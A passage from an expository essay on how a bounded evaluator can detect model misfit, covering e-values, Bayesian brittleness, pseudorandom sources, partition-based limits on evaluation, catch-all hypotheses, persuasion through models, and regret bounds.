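Kruschke's remedy works for a bounded evaluator once somebody has thought of the pattern to add. The coin predictor could estimate how strongly each flip depends on the last one, but only after acquiring a parameter for that dependence. Borsboom and Haig (2013) argue in *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church* that Gelman and Shalizi's account has the same gap. Revising a model after a failed check requires reasoning from the anomaly to a possible explanation, and refutation alone does not supply that reasoning.

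### Betting against the whole class

Testing by betting makes the alternative hypothesis explicit, but no one has to believe it. Suppose a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that a coin is fair. On the first flip, it splits its money evenly between heads and tails. Before each later flip, it puts 90% of its money on a switch and 10% on a repeat, at the odds that would be fair for a fair coin. A switch then multiplies its money by 1.8, and a repeat multiplies it by 0.2. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor's expected gain is zero.

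The payoff of such a bet is an e-value, the term for the payoff of any one-unit bet whose expected payoff is at most one if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Against the alternating machine, the bettor wins 19 times in a row and ends with 1.8^19, or about 70,800 units. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that the term is about five years old, though statisticians have used the idea in some form for most of a century.

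The coin predictor's class contains every bias, however, and so far the bettor has refuted only one. It can't refute them all with a bet that is fair or unfavourable under every bias. The class includes a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, so such a bet could return no more than its stake on either outcome. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *Testing exchangeability*, that no single sequence of bets that is fair or unfavourable under every fixed bias can make money.

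They get round it by letting the bettor play many games at once, one against each bias, and counting only its wealth in the worst game. If q is the probability that the bettor's strategy gave to the whole sequence, its wealth in the game against θ is q divided by the probability that θ gave to the sequence. The worst game is the one against the best-fitting bias, so the payoff against the class is

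E = q(data) / max over θ of p_θ(data)

If the true bias is θ*, E never exceeds the wealth in the game against θ*. That game is fair, so E is an e-value for the entire class. After 20 alternating flips, the best-fitting bias is 1/2, so the payoff is again about 70,800.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains why this kind of evidence suits an evaluator that watches a source continuously. A bettor's wealth in a fair game is called a test martingale if it starts at one and never goes negative. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of such wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. This is because a bettor that stops as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α still has an expected wealth of at most one, so it can't reach 1/α with probability greater than α. The bound also applies to E, because E never exceeds the wealth in the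 true game.

An evaluator that raises an alarm when E reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false one, however long it watches and for whatever reason it stops. The alternating machine triggers this alarm at the ninth flip. With ordinary p-values, by contrast, someone who keeps collecting data and checks after every observation will eventually get a value below 0.05 even when the hypothesis is true. The practice is common. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

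Betting also clarifies the dispute about checking. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues point out that a fair bet against a single distribution P always pays Q/P for some other distribution Q. A conventional test that rejects P at the 5% level is a bet that pays 20 units if the statistic is extreme and nothing otherwise, and its implicit Q is P restricted to the extreme outcomes. So Kruschke is right that a check favours some alternatives over others. But the evaluator can win the bet without giving Q any prior probability or thinking that it explains the source. This supports Gelman and Shalizi's claim that one can reject a model before having a credible replacement, though it doesn't settle what to do with the probabilities after a rejection.

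### Choosing a rival

The bettor did well because its strategy suited the machine. A bolder bettor, certain that the machine would keep alternating tails and heads, would have staked everything on each flip and turned one unit into about a million after 20 flips that fit the pattern. But a single unexpected flip would have left it with nothing to bet, and it could not have recovered however strong the later evidence. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues call staking everything on one outcome "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

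*Testing exchangeability* describes a bettor that needs less foresight. It divides its money among all strategies that base the probability of heads on the previous flip alone, including those that expect switches and those that expect repeats. The paper proves that the bettor's wealth grows exponentially on any sequence where the frequency of heads after a head and the frequency of heads after a tail settle at different values. On the alternating machine, it earns about 17,000 units in 20 flips, roughly a quarter of what the specialist earns.

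Some sources defeat this bettor too. One of the paper's examples prints heads, heads, tails, tails, and repeats. Heads and tails are equally common after either outcome, so the previous flip doesn't help predict the next. Twenty flips contain nine switches, almost exactly what a fair coin would produce, so the predictive check on switches also shows nothing unusual. But comparing each flip with the one two places earlier would reveal the pattern, because the two always differ. The table shows the payoffs for three bettors, each starting with one unit and betting against the best-fitting fixed bias. It includes the earlier machine that doubles the length of each run.

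| Source | 0.9 on a switch | Mixture of all one-flip rules | 0.9 on the opposite of the flip before last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, 20 flips | 70,800 | 17,100 | almost 0 |
| Heads, heads, tails, tails, 20 flips | 0.00002 | 0.07 | 39,300 |
| Doubling runs, 63 flips | almost 0 | over 100 million | almost 0 |

A low payoff doesn't indicate that the class is correct. In the middle row, the source is perfectly regular, yet two reasonable bettors lose most of their money.

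The evaluator can spread its stake over more strategies, including ones that look back two flips, three flips and so on, but this lowers the payoff it can guarantee. A bettor covering every rule that looks back k flips has to learn 2^k separate probabilities. Its guaranteed payoff is smaller than the best such rule's by a factor of roughly t^(2^(k−1)) after t flips. With one flip of memory this factor is t, which an exponentially growing payoff soon exceeds, but with ten it is t^512, which takes much longer to exceed.

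No test can detect every departure from the hypothesis class. Suppose the class contains only coins with a fixed bias, but the source uses one coin for the first flip and a coin with a different bias for all later flips. Only the first flip carries evidence of the difference, so the evaluator can never reliably detect it. An evaluator can detect misfit only if it can think of, and has the resources to compute, a statistic or rival hypothesis that happens to be sensitive to the way the source departs from the class.

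### Small errors with large effects

A misfit too small to detect is sometimes also too small to matter. Suppose an evaluator assumes that a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The evaluator calculates a probability of about 0.91 that the coin is the one that always lands heads. If the other coins actually land tails 51% of the time, the correct probability is about 0.93, so the error makes little difference.

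*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) shows that this robustness can disappear when outcomes are real numbers measured very precisely. In the paper's example, an evaluator estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5. In the evaluator's model, most outcomes are near 1 when the parameter θ is near 1, and near 0 when θ is near 0. With a uniform prior on θ, the estimate after the observation is 1/2.

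Suppose a second model is identical except that, for every θ below 0.999, outcomes in a tiny interval around 0.5 are a billion times less likely. The interval can be made so narrow that the two models give nearly the same probability to every event, and a feasible number of samples would almost certainly fail to distinguish them. But if the observation falls inside the interval, then under the second model θ is almost certainly above 0.999, and the estimate jumps from 1/2 to nearly 1. A similar change that leaves only values of θ near 0 unaffected moves the estimate to nearly 0.

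The general theorem covers far more data and far more detailed assumptions. An evaluator may fix its prior beliefs about the average outcome, the average squared outcome and any finite number of further moments, then observe as many samples as it likes. If the measurements are fine enough, some priors consistent with those beliefs still give a posterior estimate of the average arbitrarily close to 0, and others give one arbitrarily close to 1.

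One objection is that someone has to place the gap exactly where the observation will fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a search for the worst case always adapts to the data, so this objection would rule out any check of how sensitive a conclusion is to the prior. They add that brittleness and learning both arise because hypotheses give the data different probabilities. If every hypothesis gave the data the same probability, no change of prior could distort the update, but the evaluator would learn nothing.

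The reply defends the theorem but does not show how often real errors have this form. The theorem describes the worst case, and it does not apply to the coin predictor, whose source has only two possible outputs. It does show that having a model very close to the truth does not guarantee a conclusion very close to the truth. Gelman and Shalizi observe that a wrong model's effect on the quantity of interest can range from non-existent to profound, so they recommend designing checks for the errors that would damage the conclusion one wants to draw.

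### Sources that pass every affordable test

A source can also be very far from the class and still pass, if finding the difference takes too much computation. Cryptographers have a precise definition of this situation. Let X_n and Y_n be two sources whose description depends on a number n, such as the length of a secret key. A test D is a program that reads a source's output and prints 0 or 1, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such test, the difference

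|Pr[D(X_n) = 1] − Pr[D(Y_n) = 1]|

eventually becomes smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer sequence that is computationally indistinguishable from fair coin flips.

This definition covers betting strategies. Let D print 1 if a bettor's wealth ever reaches 100. On fair flips this happens at most 1% of the time, so if the bettor's calculations are efficient, it can happen only negligibly more often on pseudorandom flips. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that if no efficient program can guess a generator's next output noticeably better than chance, the generator passes every other efficient test.

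The data still contain evidence against the fair coin. Suppose the seed has 256 bits. A bettor with unlimited computing power could divide a stake of one unit equally among all 2^256 seeds and bet each share on the sequence its seed would produce. After n flips, the share on the true seed alone would be worth 2^(n−256) units, which is more than a million by flip 276. No physical computer could run this strategy, so a bounded evaluator learns nothing from those 276 flips or from the next billion.

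Cryptographers have to assume that such generators exist. This is equivalent to assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The definition also concerns what happens as n grows, whereas a particular evaluator has a fixed budget, so in practice one needs a bound on how well any test of a given running time can perform on output from a seed of a given length.

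An evaluator that treats a pseudorandom source as a fair coin will make forecasts as good as any it could compute. Its only mistake would be to infer that nobody can predict the source, because anyone with the seed can predict every output.

### What the evaluator cannot tell apart

The coin predictor has a simpler limitation, which more computing time would not remove. Any verdict it bases on its posterior ignores the order of the flips. A check on switches between heads and tails works because it can distinguish sequences that give the same posterior.

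Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory on this observation. Each agent has a partition, which divides the possible inputs into cells of inputs that the agent cannot tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. The theory's single axiom is that an agent's output depends only on which cell its input falls in. Everything the agent produces, including its verdicts and its reports about itself, is therefore the same for all inputs in a cell.

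In Mahran's setting, the evaluator sends inputs to the source and grades the replies to find out which inputs the source can tell apart. His worked example uses 20 inputs, each a solution with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it groups the inputs into ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. In its "echo test", the evaluator sends a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from the original.

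A source that misreads 8 as 3 must fail, because it gives the same reply to valid solutions ending in 3 and in 8, and that reply cannot have both final answers. A source that reads final answers correctly but ignores the reasoning can pass every time. So can a source that reads both, by returning a valid solution with the right final answer. These two sources can give identical replies to all 20 inputs, in which case the evaluator cannot tell them apart from what it observes.

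The general theorem has the same two parts. If the source cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it fails the echo test on one of them, provided the evaluator tries both. The second part concerns gradable tests, meaning those whose acceptable replies are the same for any two inputs that the evaluator cannot tell apart. If the source is at least as sharp as the evaluator, meaning it distinguishes every pair of inputs that the evaluator does, it can pass every gradable test in which each input has some acceptable reply. Passing the echo test on all inputs therefore shows that the source is at least as sharp as the evaluator, but not how much sharper, because a source with exactly the evaluator's partition and one with a much finer partition can both pass. Asking harder questions does not help the evaluator tell these sources apart if it still reads only the final answer.

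The evaluator cannot discover its own blind spots in this way either. If it is given a valid solution ending in 4 and later a flawed one ending in 4, it will give the same output for both, including any statement about its own limits. It needs another observer that can tell the two solutions apart, such as one that reads only the reasoning. Together, the evaluator and this observer could distinguish all 20 inputs. The result applies only to inputs presented separately. Showing both solutions side by side creates a new input, which the original partition doesn't cover.

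The proofs are short, and the theory's results depend mostly on the axiom and its idealisations. The axiom requires the same input to get the same reply every time, which excludes memory. Real evaluators keep notes, and real sources may answer differently after earlier questions. One can restore the axiom by treating the entire history as a single input, as the coin predictor effectively does. But 20 flips have more than a million possible histories, and the floor is certain only if the evaluator tries every input. Mahran does not estimate how many trials it would take to find a pair that the source confuses.

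Randomness also weakens the floor, but repeated trials restore it. A source that cannot tell two inputs apart but chooses its replies at random may get both right by luck. Its replies come from the same distribution in both cases, so if a share λ of them suits the first input, at most 1 − λ suits the second. The chance of passing both is therefore at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than 1/4. The chance of passing m independent trials of each input is at most 4^(−m).

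The absence of a ceiling depends on exact emulation. The theorem proves that a sharper source has *some* way of replying exactly as a source with the evaluator's partition would, but to do so the source must know how the evaluator groups inputs and be able to compute the right replies. The theory does not model either ability. A sharp source that misjudges the evaluator may fail to emulate the coarser source, so a failure does not prove that the source is coarse. Imperfect emulation might also leave clues about a source's real sharpness, but the evaluator could interpret them only by assuming in advance how different kinds of sources usually reply. It is an open question how the results change when perception is noisy, so that an agent separates two inputs only some of the time.

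Even the lower bound is modest, because it concerns only the distinctions a source can make. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged passes the echo test perfectly but cannot solve any problems.

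## Making room for hypotheses not yet formulated

A failed test of fit can show the coin predictor that no fixed bias describes its source, but Bayes's rule can still only move probability from one fixed bias to another. One remedy is to add the hypothesis "none of the others is true" in advance and give it some probability. Philosophers call this hypothesis the catch-all. In 1970 Abner Shimony made it part of a theory of scientific inference, in which scientists assign probabilities to the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed, and the catch-all covers everything else.

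### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

The catch-all has a serious defect. "Something else" doesn't give a probability to any output, so Bayes's rule has nothing to update it with.

Suppose the evaluator puts 10% on the catch-all and 90% on its formulated hypotheses, which together gave the evidence a probability of 0.01. If x is the unknown probability of the evidence under the catch-all, the catch-all's posterior is

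0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9 × 0.01)

The catch-all's posterior depends on x, the probability it gives the data. The posterior is zero if x is 0, 10% if x is 0.01, 50% if x is 0.09, and about 92% if x is 1. The evaluator's beliefs don't determine x. It could keep the whole range of posteriors, using a credal set, but that range soon covers almost every probability. The fixed-bias hypotheses together gave 20 alternating flips a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, so after those flips the catch-all's posterior could be anything from zero to 99.9998%. Choosing a value for x doesn't help either, because it turns the catch-all into one more formulated hypothesis. For example, a catch-all that treats all sequences as equally likely is the same as the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

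The ratios between the probabilities of formulated hypotheses can still be calculated, because x cancels out. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 1 in 3,000 if it is careless, so the evidence favours a careless kitchen by more than three million to one, regardless of the catch-all. But the result is surprising under either hypothesis, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated.

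The meaning of the catch-all is also in some doubt. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that "everything else" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which the evaluator by assumption cannot grasp. Wenmackers and Romeijn supply such a set, consisting of every way of assigning probabilities to the possible data. For the coin predictor, this set covers the alternating machine and every other source that prints heads and tails, but not a coin that lands on its edge. An evaluator that lacks the terms to describe an output therefore needs more than a catch-all.

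### Unconceived alternatives

Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. In the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford made a historical argument that implies the number should often be large, at least in fundamental science. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by eliminating its rivals, which is a reliable method only if the true theory is among those they considered.
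2. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence they had and that later scientists accepted.
3. Present scientists are not much better at thinking of alternatives than past ones were.
4. Therefore, today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and eliminating the known rivals is not a good enough reason to believe them.

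The physicist Pierre Duhem had made the point about elimination a century earlier. Refuting the theory that light is made of particles does not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something else. In geometry, by contrast, if two theorems contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true.

One of Stanford's main cases for the historical premise is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. An older argument for scepticism is that past theories were successful but false, so present ones probably are too. Stanford's argument is about the limits of theorists, so pointing out that present theories are more successful isn't enough to answer it.

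Many critics reject the third premise. Science now has far more people and better methods, so it may explore alternatives more thoroughly. Stanford has replied that peer review and the need for large grants may instead discourage radical ideas. Other critics accept that there are unconceived alternatives but expect them to preserve much of what current theories say. The coin predictor, for example, is wrong about how the alternating machine works but right that half its outputs are heads. The argument also has little force where the evidence for a claim doesn't depend on ruling out rivals, as when a photograph shows that Saturn has rings.

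The coin predictor does rely on elimination, because it can only shift probability from worse biases to better ones. For an evaluator like this, Stanford's argument is a good reason to distrust a high posterior, but it doesn't provide a probability for the catch-all or show what the missing alternatives predict.

### Keeping the old ratios

When the inspector adds the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated, she has to take its probability from somewhere. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that already had positive probability, their ratio should stay the same:

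P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the evaluator's belief before it becomes aware of the new possibility, and P⁺ is its belief afterwards. If A and B had 60% and 40%, and the new possibility gets 50%, A and B end up with 30% and 20%. The rule resembles ordinary updating, which preserves the ratios among the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice.

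Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence for one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they might be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to the two just being good friends.

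That example adds a new explanation, but the ratios can also change when someone only divides the old possibilities more finely. Suppose you think a cinema is equally likely to be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. You expect the owner to choose films with easy language, so you give easy language a probability of 80%. If you also think that 70% of films in easy language and 30% of those in difficult language are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 50% to 62%.

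A defender could reply that awareness grows first, with the ratios intact, and the person then learns something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that the person could learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, but has the person first revise the set of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to it. On this view, a rule such as reverse Bayesianism applies only to the extension. Schipper (2025) points out that someone who is even slightly unsure of their prior may replace it when they become aware of something new, and so appear to break the rule.

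Suppose the coin predictor has seen 20 alternating flips, ending in tails, and someone suggests the hypothesis that each flip is the opposite of the last. This hypothesis competes with every fixed bias, but it gives no reason to change the odds between a bias of 0.5 and a bias of 0.7. However, heads and tails were equally likely on the next flip, and heads should now be more likely. The evaluator should therefore preserve the ratios between complete hypotheses that compete with the new one, which is the case Wenmackers and Romeijn consider, but not the ratios between predictions, which are usually what it needs.

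### Counting old evidence for a new hypothesis

Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis outside the class has a probability of zero forever, so old evidence can never support it. Wenmackers and Romeijn's alternative, open-minded Bayesianism, lets the evaluator add such a hypothesis later. Most of the time, the evaluator states its probabilities assuming that one of its formulated hypotheses is true, and ignores the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is. When a new hypothesis is proposed, the evaluator gives it part of the catch-all's prior, as if it had been there from the start, and recalculates all its probabilities from the old data.

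If the test strips are contaminated, as the inspector's new hypothesis says, five positive tests have a probability of 1. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and she doesn't need to order any more food.

The philosopher John Earman worried that hypotheses taken from a catch-all would get smaller and smaller priors, until new ones had no real chance. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that the greater danger is giving new hypotheses too much of a chance. An open-minded evaluator that has the true hypothesis still converges to the truth if only finitely many new ones ever arrive, but it may not if they never stop arriving.

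In one example, the source is a fair coin and the evaluator already has the right hypothesis. New hypotheses keep arriving, each of which assigns probability 1 to all the flips so far and then makes a biased forecast for the next one. To stay within the prior probability reserved for the catch-all, the evaluator gives each new hypothesis half the prior of the one before.

Suppose the tenth newcomer arrives 20 flips after the ninth, and the older hypotheses gave nearly all of those flips a probability of 1/2. The tenth fits those flips at least half a million times better than the ninth, which more than makes up for having half the prior. It then has most of the posterior, and the evaluator adopts its biased forecast. Each halving of the prior requires waiting only about one more flip, so this can happen endlessly, and the forecasts never settle at 1/2.

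The true hypothesis keeps a positive prior throughout, which would guarantee convergence if the class were fixed in advance. But here the class depends on the data, and each new hypothesis gets credit for fitting flips that happened before it was added.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair removes that credit. Their forward-looking evaluator treats a new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the evaluator's own successive forecasts did. The old data then count neither for nor against the new hypothesis, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis, the evaluator's forecasts for the next output converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even if false hypotheses keep arriving. The forecasts converge because, taken together, they keep a grain of truth. It is an open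 question whether forecasts of the entire future also converge.

The drawback is that the inspector's five positive tests no longer support contaminated strips. If she gives that hypothesis a third of her probability, those tests leave it at a third, and she needs five more positive tests to favour it over a careless kitchen by about 1,560 to one. This matters less for the coin predictor, because its source keeps producing flips. If it gives 10% to "the opposite of the last flip" after 20 flips, ten more alternating flips raise that probability above 99%.

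The inspector's original reasoning still seems sound. Contaminated strips are an ordinary problem that she could have listed before ordering, whereas nobody could have written down the overfitted coin hypotheses without seeing the flips. The forward-looking rule treats both the same way because it doesn't depend on where a hypothesis came from. It also doesn't specify when to look for new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a formal test of misfit might regulate this, since an evaluator whose hypotheses fit well has little reason to accept more.

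### When the source supplies the hypothesis

A source that offers the evaluator a new way to interpret the source's outputs may have an interest in what the evaluator concludes. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a receiver who can judge explanations but cannot invent them. The receiver has a default model and a prior over the states of the world it cares about. A persuader, who has seen the same data, proposes another model. The receiver adopts the proposed model if, averaged over the prior, it makes the data at least as probable as the default model does. The receiver then updates by Bayes's rule.

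In their leading example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that one unknown chance of success, with a uniform prior, applies to all five. This is the coin predictor's class, and Laplace's rule gives the sixth company a 4/7 chance, or 57%. The persuader says the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter, which raises the forecast to 4/5. The original model gave the record a probability of 1/60, and the new one gives it 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The investor therefore adopts the new model, even if the original one is true.

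The persuader can't make the receiver believe just anything. By Bayes's rule, the posterior of a state is its prior times the probability it gives the data, divided by the total probability of the data under the model. The probability a state gives the data is at most 1, and the proposed model must fit at least as well as the default, so

posterior of a state ≤ prior of the state / probability of the data under the default

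For example, an investor thinks that 20% of managed funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high past returns. The investor therefore gives high returns a probability of 35%. A broker who says that only good funds have high returns will fail to persuade the investor, because that claim gives high returns a probability of at most 20%. The broker can instead say that good funds always have high returns and bad ones sometimes do, but can't raise the investor's belief that a fund with high returns is good above 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

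This limit soon disappears with random data. After ten flips of a fair coin, the default gives the data a probability of 1/1,024, so a suitable model can make the receiver certain of any state that had a prior of at least 1/1,024. More data of this kind gives the persuader more freedom, although data with only one plausible interpretation would reduce it. Similarly, Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, finds that a well-meaning sender can do harm by disclosing everything when a self-interested narrator will interpret it.

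Hearing the true model from someone else may not help the receiver, because the true model of a random process fits any particular outcome badly. Competition pushes persuaders towards models that make the past look inevitable. If a model makes the data inevitable in every state, the data provide no evidence about which state is true, and the receiver keeps its prior.

These results follow from the adoption rule, and real people may be more careful than it assumes. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a receiver who ignores the persuader's motives and the fact that the persuader chose the model after seeing the data. They report that their main results survive if the receiver demands a better fit from a more biased persuader. A source that can offer a perfect fit can meet even that higher standard.

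### Penalties and new predictions

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, and the source then says, "This exact sequence was fixed in advance." The observed sequence has probability 1 under that hypothesis and 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. A receiver who adopts whichever hypothesis fits best will therefore accept the source's claim, however the coin landed.

The evaluator can protect itself by deciding before the first flip how much probability such hypotheses deserve. Suppose it gives 90% to a fair coin and 10% to "the sequence is fixed", divided equally among the 1,024 possible sequences. After ten flips, only one fixed sequence is left. It fits perfectly, so its weight stays at its prior of 0.1/1,024. The fair coin's weight falls to 0.9/1,024. The probability that the sequence was fixed is therefore still 10%, because dividing the prior among 1,024 sequences exactly cancels the gain in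 fit.

A penalty needn't treat all sequences alike. If the evaluator had given "alternate, starting with heads" a prior probability of 1% and a fair coin 99%, ten matching flips would have moved the odds on alternation from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour.

This protection works even if the source sees the data before choosing its hypothesis. The evaluator divides at most one unit among all possible hypotheses. The score of the source's hypothesis is its share times the probability it gave the data, divided by the fair coin's probability for the same data. This score can't exceed the total payoff of a bettor who backed every hypothesis with its share, so it is an e-value against the fair coin. If the coin is fair, the source has at most a 1% chance of finding any hypothesis that scores 100 or more.

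An evaluator can set penalties for hypotheses it has not thought of by fixing a language in advance and halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra binary digit its description needs. This gives more protection than the approach Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention, in which receivers might give less weight to models that seem complex. Their receivers would assign those weights after hearing the models, so the source could influence what seems simple. Under the fixed language, a true hypothesis with a long description has a low prior probability. If it needs 30 more digits than the fair-coin hypothesis, it must fit the data about a billion times better before the two are equally probable. If the language can't express it, its prior probability is zero.

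The other protection is to ignore the old flips and ask the source to predict the next ten. If the coin is fair, a single prediction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. The evaluator needs no language or measure of complexity for this, but it must count the attempts. A source that sends a different prediction to each of 1,024 evaluators is certain to give one of them a correct prediction, and that evaluator may not know about the others. Aina proves a related result for receivers who hear several models before the data arrive and later adopt the one that fits best. The persuader has a lot of scope to persuade them even without knowing what data they will observe. The shares therefore have to cover everything the source proposes, whether before or after the data.

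New data can take a long time to arrive. In the business book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins selected 11 companies whose shares had performed exceptionally well for 15 years and offered what they had in common as advice. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a model in which these companies had made a lasting leap fitted Collins's data eight times better than a model in which their average returns had never changed. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies performed slightly worse than the market, and when those years are included, the lasting-leap model fits 25% worse than the no-change model. The book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–2017. Some evaluators cannot get new data at all, because the event they want to explain will not happen again.

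Correct predictions also support only the part of a hypothesis that they test. "Alternate forever" and "alternate for 1,000 flips, then print tails" make the same predictions until flip 1,001. Before then, unless the evaluator has separate reasons to trust the source's skill, it can choose between them only by its penalty, which favours the shorter description whether or not it is true.

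## Guarantees that need no true hypothesis

Penalties and new predictions help an evaluator choose among hypotheses that somebody has formulated, but they do not help if all of those hypotheses are false. Learning theorists therefore look for guarantees that hold without a complete and correct description of the source. One kind compares the evaluator's losses with those of its best hypothesis. Another uses hypotheses that can be true while describing only part of the source's behaviour.

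### Keeping up with the best hypothesis

An evaluator's regret is its total loss minus that of a benchmark, such as the best hypothesis in its class. A standard way to keep regret low is the exponential-weights algorithm, or Hedge, which *MetaCURL* (2024) sets out step by step. The N hypotheses start with equal weights. In each round the evaluator:

1. averages the hypotheses' predictions, using their current weights;
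2. sees the output and works out each hypothesis's loss ℓ, a number between 0 and 1;
3. multiplies each hypothesis's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a learning rate;
4. rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The guarantee comes from tracking the total weight before rescaling. After T rounds the total is at least the best hypothesis's own share, e^(−ηL*)/N, where L* is that hypothesis's total loss. In each round the total also shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the weighted average loss. If the loss is convex, as absolute error is, the evaluator's own loss is never more than m. Putting the two facts together gives

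regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the right-hand side, which becomes √((T/2) ln N). The theorem is in Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. With 10 hypotheses and 1,000 rounds, the evaluator's total loss is at most about 34 more than the best hypothesis's. If the evaluator doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, it can lower the learning rate as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, or about 48 in the example.

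The argument does not depend on where the outputs come from, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm.

Bayes's rule is a special case. If the loss is log-loss and η is 1, then e^(−ℓ) is the probability the hypothesis assigned to the output, so step 3 is ordinary updating. Log-loss can exceed 1, but a simpler argument works here. The evaluator assigns the whole sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best hypothesis assigns it, so the evaluator's regret is at most ln N, however long the sequence is. For the coin predictor, which has a continuum of biases, a similar calculation gives a limit of ln(T + 1). Over 1,000 flips from any source, its total log-loss is at most about 6.9 more than that of the best fixed bias.

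### When low regret means little

On 1,000 flips of the alternating machine, the best fixed bias is 1/2, which has a total log-loss of 693. The coin predictor can therefore have a loss of 700 and still meet the guarantee, even though it never learns that the flips alternate. A forecaster that gave each switch a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 11.

The same thing can happen with 10 hypotheses and absolute error. If the best hypothesis is wrong in half of the 1,000 rounds, the bound permits a loss of 534, while an evaluator that said "1/2" every time would lose 500.

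The regret bound grows slowly as hypotheses are added. A million hypotheses raise it from 34 to only 83, although the evaluator has to run all of them in every round. If the class contains one hypothesis for each of the 2^1000 possible sequences, one of them is certain to make no mistakes, but the regret bound is 589, which is again worse than saying "1/2". The evaluator needs a class that is small compared with the number of sequences and still contains a good hypothesis, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose such a class.

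A different problem arises when the source reacts to the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against the copycat strategy tit-for-tat. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. An evaluator that always defects earns 1,004 points in 1,000 rounds. Given the moves that tit-for-tat made, defecting was the better choice in every round, so the evaluator has no regret. It would have earned 3,000 points if it had always cooperated.

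The benchmark can also understate the loss an evaluator would have had by following the best hypothesis, because the outputs can depend on the evaluator's predictions. Putnam's program, for example, prints whichever outcome the evaluator thinks less likely. If the evaluator weighs "always heads" against "always tails", the program forces a loss of at least 500 in 1,000 rounds, and the better of the two hypotheses loses at most 500 on the same outputs. But if the evaluator had predicted heads every time, the program would have printed tails every time, for a loss of 1,000.

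In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) calls the goal behind this kind of regret "modest". It covers only "short-term counterfactuals", in which the evaluator changes its action in a single round and everything before that round stays the same. A more ambitious benchmark would account for what the source would have done if the evaluator had behaved differently from the start. No method can do well by that standard against every source. One source might punish the evaluator forever for cooperating in the first round, and another might do so for defecting. The evaluator has to move before it knows which one it faces.

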